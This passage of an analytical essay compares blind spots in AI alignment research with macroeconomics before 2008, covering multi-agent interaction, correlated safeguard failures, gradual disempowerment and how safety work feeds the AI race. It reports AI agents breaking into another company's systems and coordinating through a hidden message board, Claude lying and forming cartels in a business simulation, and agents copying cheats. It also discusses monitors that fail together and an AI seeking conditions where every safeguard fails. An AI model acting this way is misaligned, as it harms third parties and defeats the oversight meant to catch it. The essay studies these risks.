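The first condition is that the mechanism matters to outcomes. The experiments show that interaction can change what agents do, but most take place in artificial settings with low stakes. Anderson describes a real incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during tests of their hacking skills in 2026. The agents set up a hidden message board, used one another's methods, and in at least one case reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing it. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less inclined to refuse, so we can't infer much from the incident about how often this would happen in ordinary use. The agents who found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. But the incident does show that agents can coordinate without being asked, and that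 this can help them do damage outside the laboratory.

On the second condition, the advice that companies rely on still largely leaves interaction out. When AI companies release a model, they report their safety tests in a system card. In August 2026 Anderson found only two sets of multi-agent tests in these cards: some basic ones for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Anderson works for an organisation that wants more such tests, but anyone can check the claim by reading the cards. Vending Bench Arena has already proved useful. It showed Claude lying to competitors and forming illegal cartels, which Anthropic attributed partly to training meant to help it resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left the training it held responsible out of a later model, the behaviour disappeared.

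Hammond and colleagues say the field left interaction out because groups of advanced agents were rare and because researchers had not yet solved even the simpler problem of making one system safe. These reasons resemble the calm period and the need for tractability that led macroeconomists to leave out finance. Neither reason is evidence that interaction is harmless.

By these standards, interaction was probably a blind spot until about 2025, although some researchers had already pointed it out. It is no longer badly neglected as a research topic. The 2025 survey of alignment work already had a group of papers partly devoted to it, and Vaid cites three other studies from 2026 in which cheating passed from agent to agent. It is now neglected mainly in the tests that companies run before a release. Macroeconomics had a similar gap between research and advice in 2007, but AI's gap is much newer,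 and companies could narrow it without new theory. A company can count how many agents read each shared file in its own products, and it could plant a cheat, as Vaid did, to estimate how readily they copy.

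## Possible omission: failures shared by models and safeguards

Agents in a team can pick up bad habits from one another, but AI systems can also fail together without contact, because companies build them in similar ways. This matters most when one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. No safeguard works every time, so companies use several, hoping that each will stop what the others miss, an approach engineers call defence in depth. The psychologist James Reason compared it to slices of Swiss cheese, which let an accident through only where their holes line up. OpenAI lists defence in depth among the core principles of its safety work, and Google DeepMind appeals to it when discussing misuse, as Dung and Mai point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2026).

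### Adding up imperfect safeguards

Suppose a company has three safeguards: a monitor that watches what an AI system does, another that reads its reasoning, and a filter on its answers. Each misses 10 percent of dangerous failures. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. Now suppose that in 5 percent of cases some shared condition disables all three. They might all rely on AI models that have never seen a certain kind of problem, for instance. Each safeguard still misses 10 percent overall, so in the remaining 95 percent of cases it misses a fraction q, where

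0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10

This gives q = 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. A failure gets past all three safeguards if the shared condition holds, or if it doesn't hold and all three happen to miss:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05 + 0.00014 ≈ 0.0501

About 5 percent of failures now get through, 50 times as many as before. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the total only from 5.01 to 5.00 percent, whereas a fourth independent one would have cut it to a tenth.

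A company that tested each safeguard separately would measure a miss rate of 10 percent in both situations. To tell the two situations apart, it has to run the safeguards on the same cases. Out of 1,000 failures, the first safeguard misses about 100. If the safeguards are independent, the second misses about 10 of those 100, and the third misses one of those 10. With the shared condition, the second misses 53 of the 100, and the third misses 50 of those 53.

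The best safeguard to add may therefore be one that misses more failures than the alternatives. Suppose a company's only safeguard misses 10 percent of failures, and it can add one of two others. The first misses 5 percent, but the existing safeguard misses all of these too, so 5 percent still get through. The second misses 20 percent, but its misses are independent of the existing safeguard's, so 2 percent get through. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from most others to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

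### The same sum in mortgage securities

Bankers relied on this arithmetic to make the mortgage securities that shadow banks held before 2008. Golub and colleagues describe how a bank usually pooled many mortgages and sold claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The equity tranche, about 3 percent of the pool, took the first losses. The mezzanine tranche, another 15 to 20 percent, took the next. The senior tranche, about 80 percent, lost money only once the other two had nothing left. If a pool of 100 is divided into 3, 17 and 80 and losses come to 10, the equity holders lose all 3, the mezzanine holders lose 7 and the senior holders lose nothing. Losses above 20 seemed so unlikely that rating agencies typically gave the senior tranche their top grade, AAA.

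*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) gives an example with the same numbers as the three safeguards. Three bonds each have a 10 percent chance of default, and the holder of the senior claim loses money only if all three default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.1 percent. If the bonds always default together, it is 10 percent, the same as for someone holding a single bond.

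Bankers then pooled the riskier tranches of many securities and sliced them again. The top tranches of these new pools often got high ratings too. By the middle of 2007, 37,000 American securities of this general kind had the top rating, AAA. Worldwide, about 60 percent of such products were AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds. The agencies later downgraded to "junk" 27 of 30 AAA tranches that the investment bank Merrill Lynch created in 2007 by repackaging such loans.

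Pooling loans protects investors against the bad luck of individual borrowers, but not against something that makes borrowers default together, such as a nationwide fall in house prices. Coval and colleagues stress that senior tranches therefore lost money mainly in the worst times, and that investors should have demanded a higher return for holding them. Adding safeguards likewise does little against a condition that makes them all fail together. In the example above, the shared condition accounts for more than 99 percent of the failures that get past all three safeguards, so a company with many safeguards has mostly protected itself against the failures that were easiest to stop.

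The rating agencies did consider the correlation of defaults. They could ignore it when rating one company's bonds at a time, but their software for rating pools needed an estimate of it. According to Golub and colleagues, the agencies' mistake was to assume that the correlation would stay low indefinitely. The agencies thus made the same mistake as the macroeconomists who trusted evidence from calm decades.

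### Alignment techniques that could fail together

Dung and Mai asked which alignment techniques might have holes in the same places. They circulated their paper in 2025 and presented it in 2026 at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They compared seven techniques:

- training on human feedback
- training on AI feedback, in which another AI system judges the answers by written principles
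- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system
- debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge
- representation engineering, which finds a network's internal signals for a concept such as honesty and changes them
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into pieces for weaker systems, then trains a stronger system on the results
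- Scientist AI, Bengio's design for a system that explains and predicts but does not act

For each technique, they judged whether seven conditions would create a real chance of failure.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Systems learn to deceive their trainers early on | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
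| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a system misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |
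| Developers cannot or will not pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

The three techniques that developers can add most cheaply to today's systems have nearly the same weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six, and human feedback has all of these except vulnerability to collusion between AI systems. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the way developers build such systems, first training a network on a huge amount of text and then adjusting it using judgements of its answers. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the shared weaknesses but would cost much more.

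These are judgements by two researchers in philosophy and computer science, rather than measurements, and they call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their text and table also disagree in places. For instance, the text describes iterated amplification as open to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as vulnerable to neither. They also left out monitoring, testing and AI control, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the techniques they assessed.

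Techniques that share a weakness don't always fail together. Suppose early deception has a 10 percent chance of arising, and when it does, each of two techniques has a separate 50 percent chance of failing. Each technique then fails 5 percent of the time. Both fail 2.5 percent of the time, which is ten times the rate if their failures were independent and half the rate if they always failed together. The table can't distinguish these cases because it records only whether a technique could fail.

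Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since in their table the two share only one weakness, which is that good behaviour may fail to generalise. The combination looks less complete once resource demands are included. Representation engineering needs few resources, but using it doesn't reduce the resources debate needs, and nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose system.

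### Models that make the same mistakes

Several of the safeguards companies use are AI models, and researchers have measured how similar such models' errors are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, with 71 and 349 models. They looked only at questions both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most right answers. On the smaller leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

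Some of this agreement comes from wrong answers that would tempt anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how attractive each wrong option is. The adjustment helps identify unusually similar pairs of models, but it also removes from the measurement the mistakes that all models share, which are the worst kind for a safeguard.

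Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In the data that Kim and colleagues used, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points, and more accurate models made more similar mistakes even when their makers and designs differed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure of similarity is

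κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. They compared models of similar ability from different developers, and κ rose with ability.

Newer models show the pattern too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right on 91 to 93 percent of one set of 400 comparisons. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and two of them made the same mistake about 7.7 times as often as two independent judges would. By the formula used earlier for researchers with similar errors, the three are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models were worth about 3.5.

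Errors in the answer key could explain part of this correlation. When the key is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. If 3 percent of the labels were wrong, independent judges that scored 92 percent would appear to have a correlation of about 0.3. That is well below 0.56, but it makes the exact figure less reliable, especially for very accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed their estimate for the ten smaller judges, but those judges made many more real mistakes.

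Forecasts can be checked without an answer key because events show which were right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three companies on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because the human range comes from earlier research and any forecaster will be wrong about a truly surprising event.

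For a company that relies on several safeguards, the share of failures that gets past all of them matters more than the correlation between pairs. In the first example, the correlation between any two of the three safeguards is about 0.47. With the same miss rates and correlations, the share of failures that gets past all three could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5.3 percent, depending on how many of the failures missed by two safeguards are also missed by the third.

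Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and all of them got the same 17 wrong (5.2 percent). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2 percent. Chen compares this with the pricing of mortgage securities, and the rating agencies' software did use the same family of statistical models. Seventeen problems is a small number, though, and the automatic grader could have rejected some correct answers. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, each question was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models, but with that many models, at least one is likely to guess correctly. When Chen asked 79 such questions without the options, all the models failed the same 10.

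Researchers don't yet know why the errors are so similar. Shared training data is an obvious possible cause. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of the trend. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a common method for learning preferences, and the models' errors became slightly less similar. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different type of AI judge, and found correlated errors even between the two types. It lists several possible causes, including shared training and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't distinguish between them.

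### When one model judges another

If a judge would make the same mistake as the model it is checking, it marks the mistake as correct. At the rate Kim and colleagues found on the smaller leaderboard, on 1,000 questions that both would get wrong, the judge would approve 600 of the model's answers, compared with 333 if their errors were unrelated. Models less accurate than the judge therefore tended to get scores that were too high, especially if they came from the judge's company.

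Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, using 9 judges and 39 models. The judges marked written answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the solutions. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 percent correct. When both models took the questions as a multiple-choice test, the Llama model did better, scoring 51 percent against 41. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. This is a correlation, and the researchers could not make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability.

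Taking a majority vote among several judges helps less than it seems to. On 300 comparisons from a dataset made for safety training, the GPT, Claude and Grok judges averaged 71 percent accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68 percent of the time. Ties counted as errors, which may have lowered the vote's accuracy a little. Adding eight other models, five of them small and weaker, raised it to 71 percent. The weaker judges helped because they made different mistakes. But on the first set of comparisons, where the three strong judges were far more accurate, their vote was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the mixed group.

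Alignment researchers also use AI judges to score experiments. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers and tested whether ten judges preferred the better ones. The result was statistically significant in 79 percent of the draws when they counted every vote as separate evidence, and in 52 percent when they counted each pair once. Researchers who count every vote separately can therefore be too confident about whether a safety technique works, as well as about whether a particular answer is safe.

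All these studies measure mistakes about facts, mathematics or the quality of an answer. A monitor instead has to notice when a system is doing something dangerous, and it may do this well even if it would fail the same maths problems as the system. The similarity of models' errors is therefore a good reason to measure how often a system and its monitor fail together, but it can't replace that measurement. The calculation above, based on mortgage pools, is also too optimistic for safeguards because a capable AI system with bad aims, unlike a fall in house prices, might look for situations in which all its safeguards fail.

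### A known problem of unknown size

Alignment researchers can reasonably reply that they already know about shared failures. Goel and colleagues warned about them in early 2025, and several groups have measured them since. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for regulators, executives and engineers, warns that agreement among similar models can look like successful checking when all of them are wrong. Some techniques differ from the rest, as the table shows, and so does AI control. Companies can also use safeguards that need no AI judgement, such as a spending limit enforced by ordinary software.

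This reply rules out a blind spot in the research, but the definition of a blind spot concerns the models behind a field's advice. It therefore matters whether a company deciding if a system is safe to release knows how often its safeguards miss the same cases, or only how well each one works. Outsiders could check this in system cards, as Anderson did for tests of interacting agents. Dung and Mai knew of no earlier study devoted to which alignment techniques fail together, so companies had little research to draw on before 2025.

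If the advice leaves out joint failure, the likely cause is how researchers work. Goel and colleagues point out that researchers develop separate fixes for separate problems, while a company has to use them all at once. A paper about one technique is easier to write and to compare with earlier work. Goel and colleagues also cite two safeguards that were supposed to complement each other. One trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and the other is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from it, but they turned out to work in much the same way. No evidence suggests that safeguards generally overlap too little to matter.

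The rating agencies knew about correlation but used too low a value for it, and investors lost money. AI companies could likewise underestimate how often their safeguards fail together if they test each layer of a defence in depth only separately. They can test the layers together by running all of them on the same staged failures and counting the cases that every layer misses. By the earlier rule for clean tests, a company would need about 3,000 staged failures without a joint miss to show that fewer than one failure in 1,000 gets through. The staged failures would also have to include the conditions that might disable every layer, so the company needs some idea of what its safeguards have in common before it begins.

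## Possible omission: competition and institutions around AI

A company's safeguards all depend on its decisions about how much to spend on them, how long to test a system and when to release it. Dung and Mai's list of conditions that could defeat several techniques at once includes developers being unable or unwilling to pay for safety. How much a company will pay depends on its rivals, customers, investors and government, and the main alignment frameworks include none of these. They assume a developer who wants a safe system and address how to build one.

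Such an omission could hide two dangers. Systems that do exactly as they are told could still weaken the institutions that protect people, and safety research could speed up the race to build stronger systems.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever rebels. It notes that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. For example, people in rich countries can buy coffee because they earn money and a long chain of strangers earns money by supplying it.

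People influence these institutions openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also because the institutions can't run without them. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Their nearest example of one is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, so its rulers can be less attentive to citizens.

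AI could make many more states like this. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers earn 60, and the government taxes all income at 30 percent. A general strike costs the treasury at least 18 of its 30 in revenue. If AI systems do nearly all the work and people earn only 5, the same strike costs 1.5. The workers still have the right to strike, but the government has much less reason to respond.

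Competition would drive the change. A company that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Where institutions already reward something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI systems would supply it more effectively. Companies that profit from replacing people could also spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would end up unable to command resources or influence decisions, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

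Making each AI system obedient doesn't prevent this. A company tells its system to cut costs, a ministry tells its own to decide cases faster, and both get what they asked for. The harm comes from the combined effect of all the requests, as it did when 10,000 copies of a system gave the same sensible advice to sell a share. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual systems are not sufficient, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for the rest of the problem.

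### How well the argument holds up

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions may fail to keep one another in check because influence runs in both directions. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape both law and culture. A government could act as a check by taxing the profits from AI and sharing them out, but this would also make households dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them.

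People could instead keep some power by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich this way, but they expect AI systems to make more and more of the decisions. They cite an essay about England's landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats' loss was milder than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, since they lost power to other people and few went hungry.

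The evidence from oil states is also mixed. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and is still a democracy. But it already had strong democratic institutions and still needed its citizens to work and pay taxes, so its case doesn't test the full argument. It suggests that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. If so, much depends on how strong they are when AI takes over the work.

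Obedient AI might also be part of the solution. People with loyal and very capable AI advisers could spot a harmful law early and negotiate with millions of others who had advisers too. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose such AI delegates. But if a country that sees the danger acts on it alone, it still gives up economic gains that its rivals keep. The delegates would have to make it easier for rivals to reach and enforce agreements, and nobody has shown that they can.

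*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this whole class of scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption needs a defence, because AI development relies on chip factories, power grids and courts that enforce contracts. If institutions decayed badly enough, progress might stall, or the gradual decline might become a sudden crisis that people would at least notice.

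### How safety work feeds the race

Safety research can change the competition that its frameworks leave out. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions and avoid embarrassing answers also makes it easier to sell. If the method halves failures per use but the better product is used three times as much, total failures rise by half.

Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that people who set out to make AI safe did much of the work that started the current race. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, where he worked on its safety team, and OpenAI in 2021. One of his main examples is training on human feedback. Paul Christiano (not the economist Lawrence Christiano) and his colleagues at OpenAI justified it as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't check. It also made the product much better. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small model trained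 this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

OpenAI then built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers a colleague presenting it as an alignment project, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment worked on it. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's success drew many billions of dollars into AI.

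The other two leading companies followed a similar path. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and helped start its first large language model. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant so that researchers would have something to align.

Some researchers defended such work by arguing that faster progress now would use up the easy gains and make later progress slower and safer. Ngo objects that people concerned about safety found reasons to advance nearly every ingredient of AI, so no scarce ingredient was left to slow progress.

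Christiano has argued, however, that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. The raters' preference for the small model may also overstate its quality, because OpenAI had trained that model to please raters.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, gave the best answer in the comments under Ngo's essay. He thinks it is basically inevitable that progress on alignment speeds up sales, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He says he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and should change course if those choices made things worse. But he thinks Ngo assumed the benefits were close to zero. Today's systems could do great damage but mostly don't. They reason in words that people can monitor, and they can help with tasks that no program can check, including making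 the next system safe. Marks thinks safety research deserves some of the credit.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of that to luck. He criticized researchers for accepting weak arguments for work they wanted to do anyway, and for rarely challenging one another about it. He didn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he thought nobody could reliably work out what would otherwise have happened.

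To settle the matter, they would need to know how much safety work a method does and how much sooner it makes very capable systems arrive. Suppose researchers need ten more years of work to make such systems safe, and the systems are eight years away, which leaves the researchers two years short. A new method does one year of the work. If it also brings the systems forward by two years, the researchers end up three years short, but if it brings them forward by six months, they are only a year and a half short. Marks is right that a method can bring the systems forward and still help, as the second case shows. But nobody has measured either number for any of the methods in dispute.

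Another commenter argues that companies will fix embarrassing faults on their own, so solving these early gains nothing. On this view, researchers should work on problems that companies have no commercial reason to notice. Someone replied that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix long before it is serious enough for the world to wait for a solution. Early work on a commercial problem can therefore still help, but probably less than it seems.

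Researchers get little reward for holding back ideas that could speed up AI. Kulveit, who also commented on the essay, recalls that in early 2023 his research group discussed how to get more out of language models, for example by giving them space to write down intermediate thoughts. The group decided that this would mainly speed up AI, so it wrote nothing about it and worked on other things. For some time afterwards, he says, the group had trouble keeping people and raising money. A researcher's claim to have held back a good idea is hard to check, so a funder who rewarded such claims would encourage false ones.

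### A developer slows down

By 2026 people inside the companies were openly describing competition as a danger. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down. He said Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. But limits on the pace of AI would need agreement among companies, with help from governments, and eventually between countries.

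Anthropic then took some steps by itself. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees into work such as alignment from teams that make its models more capable.

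The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses it to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of the six weeks, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

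The 14-day wait could matter more, since it applies again to every new frontier model. If Anthropic keeps it up, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates a 37-day delay in the arrival of superintelligence. It uses the same group's model, so it does not independently confirm Lifland's estimates, which he stresses are very uncertain.

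Days of delay are also an incomplete measure, because Anthropic wanted the six weeks to protect and align one particular model. The time may serve that purpose well without changing when dangerous systems arrive. But Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and by these estimates Anthropic's own steps add far less time than that.

Competition limits what any one company can achieve by waiting. Suppose three companies would reach some dangerous ability after 10, 11 and 13 months. If only the leader waits six weeks, it gets there after 11½ months, but the second company still gets there after 11. The world gains one month, and would gain no more if the leader waited longer. If all three companies wait six weeks, the world gains the full six weeks.

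Amodei's answer to this is what he calls the Race to the Top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they tell the companies they turned down, as he asks them to, those companies become more interested in it. This is his own account of his company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means competition for staff can push towards safety as well as away from it. He admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

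Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races at once, and that this is a bad trade-off if its own safety standards are too low. Whether he is right depends on the same two numbers as the dispute between Ngo and Marks, but for a whole company.

### Whether this is a job for governance

Alignment researchers can reply that competition and institutions belong to AI governance, a separate field that studies laws, standards and agreements. This defence is partly right, because someone looking for deception inside a neural network doesn't need a theory of political institutions and probably wouldn't develop a good one.

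Macroeconomists had the same defence in 2007, since finance specialists and supervisors studied the banks. But the danger was the effect weak banks would have on output, which neither macroeconomists nor those studying the banks treated as their job to study.

AI has a similar gap between specialities. Alignment researchers can estimate how much a method reduces failures, but usually not how much sooner it leads a company to release a product. Forecasters who estimate how many days a delay gains can't estimate how much safer those days will make the next system. If each group treats the other's subject as fixed, neither will discover that a safety method has changed the pace of AI competition.

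A few people do work on the connection. Kulveit's group in Prague studies systems made up of many people and AIs, and his co-authors on the disempowerment paper include researchers at ARIA and at universities in Montreal and Toronto. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which would draw on ecology and institutional economics as well as computer science. They also suggest measuring things such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and AI's share of national income. Nobody seems to have counted the people who do such work. Arb Research's survey of the field can't provide the number because it left out policy, a choice that suggests how firmly people in the field separate the two subjects.

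### How much of this is a blind spot

Competition among developers clearly affects outcomes, but it fails the second condition because it is hardly missing from the advice. Amodei, who runs one of the companies that alignment researchers advise, has written two essays about competition in three months.

The effect of safety work on competition is a better candidate. Ngo and Marks disagree about almost everything else, but both think that alignment research speeds up commercial AI and that this could matter a great deal. Yet the main frameworks have no variable for it. Researchers who test a new training method report its effect on the system's behaviour but not on the company's release date. Marks's defence is that the benefits may outweigh the harm, which is not evidence that the harm is small. More likely, researchers omit the effect because it is hard to measure, seems to belong to another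 field, and might reflect badly on their own work. This is probably a blind spot, although a recent and openly debated one.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to judge. The frameworks leave it out, and the evidence neither rules it out nor establishes that it will happen. Economists who ignored bank runs could have read about dozens of them, but no society has yet stopped needing most of its people. There is therefore no record of how institutions would treat people in that situation. For the same reason, the fact that institutions have served people fairly well so far is weak evidence that they will continue to.

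## How macroeconomics examined itself after 2008

The 2008 crisis showed macroeconomists what their models lacked, so they could add it and see whether their forecasts and advice improved. Central banks, the IMF and several groups of academics have tried to do this since then, and the inflation of 2021 to 2023 tested their work. Alignment researchers are in a harder position, because nobody can yet check how institutions would treat people they no longer needed.

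### Finance enters the models

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York was early to add finance to its model, and its economists recorded the results. *DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (Cai, Del Negro and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the bank began with a three-equation model in about 2004. In 2008 it moved to a larger one, fitted to data on output, inflation, hours worked, labour's share of income and the Fed's policy rate, none of which measures credit. In 2010 the team added the financial accelerator and data on the credit spread, a change it felt was overdue. From June 2011 the new model's forecasts went to the committee that sets American interest rates.

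Cai and colleagues then compared the forecasts that the bank actually made between March 2011 and March 2016 with other people's. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error,

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) / N]

where each e is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, and N is the number of forecasts. Up to two years ahead, the model's growth forecasts were about as accurate as those of private forecasters. They were notably better than the median projection of the Fed's own policymakers, especially at longer horizons. Early in 2011 the policymakers expected growth to exceed 4 percent, while the model predicted a slow recovery, which is what happened. On inflation the model did worse than the policymakers up to two years ahead and slightly better after that.

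To find out how much of this was due to finance, the team reran forecasts for 21 dates using models with and without financial frictions. The Smets-Wouters model, which has none, was considerably less accurate, especially on output.

The model without finance did badly because it attributed the recession to shocks that fade quickly. Suppose output is 6 percent below normal and a model assumes that half of any gap closes within a year. It forecasts 3 percentage points of extra growth. If growth turns out to be ordinary, the gap is still 6 percent, so the model attributes the miss to a new temporary shock and again forecasts 3 extra points. In the model with finance, a shock to the risk premium holds down growth for almost three years. That model can also forecast a fast recovery, and it did so correctly when given data from April 1982, when high interest rates had caused the slump.

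These results support the repair, but 21 overlapping forecasts from one recovery are a small sample, and the model's own team did the study. A naive forecast that growth would equal its past average was as accurate on output as the model with finance, though the naive forecast for inflation was far worse. On output, then, the repair mostly removed an error that a forecaster without any model would not have made. Cai and colleagues reply, fairly, that forecasting is only a test of a model whose main purpose is to analyse policy, which an average can't do.

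The repaired model still has no bank runs. Cai and colleagues expect such models will have to change again, perhaps by becoming nonlinear or including different kinds of household. In *Less is more*, Tamim Bayoumi (2023), who once ran the IMF division that produces its main forecasts, writes that economists had learned much about finance but had not yet agreed on a macroeconomic model that includes financial risk.

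### Comparing models and arguing about the core

Another response was to make models easier to compare. Volker Wieland, an economist at Goethe University Frankfurt, and his colleagues built the Macroeconomic Model Data Base, a public archive that now holds more than a hundred models. They rewrote the models in a common form so that anyone can put the same interest-rate rule into all of them, apply the same shock and compare the results. A central bank can then look for a rule that works tolerably well in many models instead of perfectly in one. Outsiders can run the code themselves, so they need not rely on the judgement of the academics who built the archive.

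In *Model Uncertainty in Macroeconomics* (2017), Michael Binder, Wieland and two colleagues used this approach to compare newer models that include finance with earlier generations. The predicted effects of monetary policy varied more among the newer models, depending on which financial friction their builders had chosen. This is useful for a central bank to know, since the earlier models' predictions were closer together partly because they left finance out. But comparing models can't reveal a mechanism that every model in the archive lacks.

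The Rebuilding Macroeconomic Theory project examined what macroeconomic models had in common. David Vines and Samuel Wills of Oxford asked prominent macroeconomists, both defenders and critics of the standard model, whether it was still fit for purpose. They published the answers in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* in 2018 and drew four recommendations from them: give more weight to financial frictions, relax the assumption of rational expectations, include different kinds of people, and base the model on more realistic accounts of behaviour. In a second round in 2020, they argued for models with more than one possible equilibrium, which are needed to represent a rollover crisis. The project had access only to what economists publish, and no central bank had to act on its recommendations.

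Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate known for his work on markets in which some people know more than others, wrote the harshest contribution. In *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong* (2018), he argued that DSGE models start from the wrong account of how people and firms behave. He thought deep downturns mattered most, and that the models explain little about them because they treat finance inadequately and rely on a representative agent. He wanted economists to start from different benchmark models.

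Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt replied to Stiglitz in their 2018 defence of DSGE models. They said he was describing an old version of the models. Recent ones had households with different amounts of wealth, lenders who could suffer runs, and interest rates that could get stuck at zero. In their view, DSGE models are a flexible way to work out how the many parts of an economy interact, and the crisis showed which parts to add.

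Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft, thinks that adding parts to the DSGE model is a mistake. In *Cordon of Conformity* (2021), he welcomes the Oxford project's call for models with several equilibria but expects the project to fail because it keeps the DSGE model at the centre. He lists ten of the model's weaknesses that he considers beyond repair.

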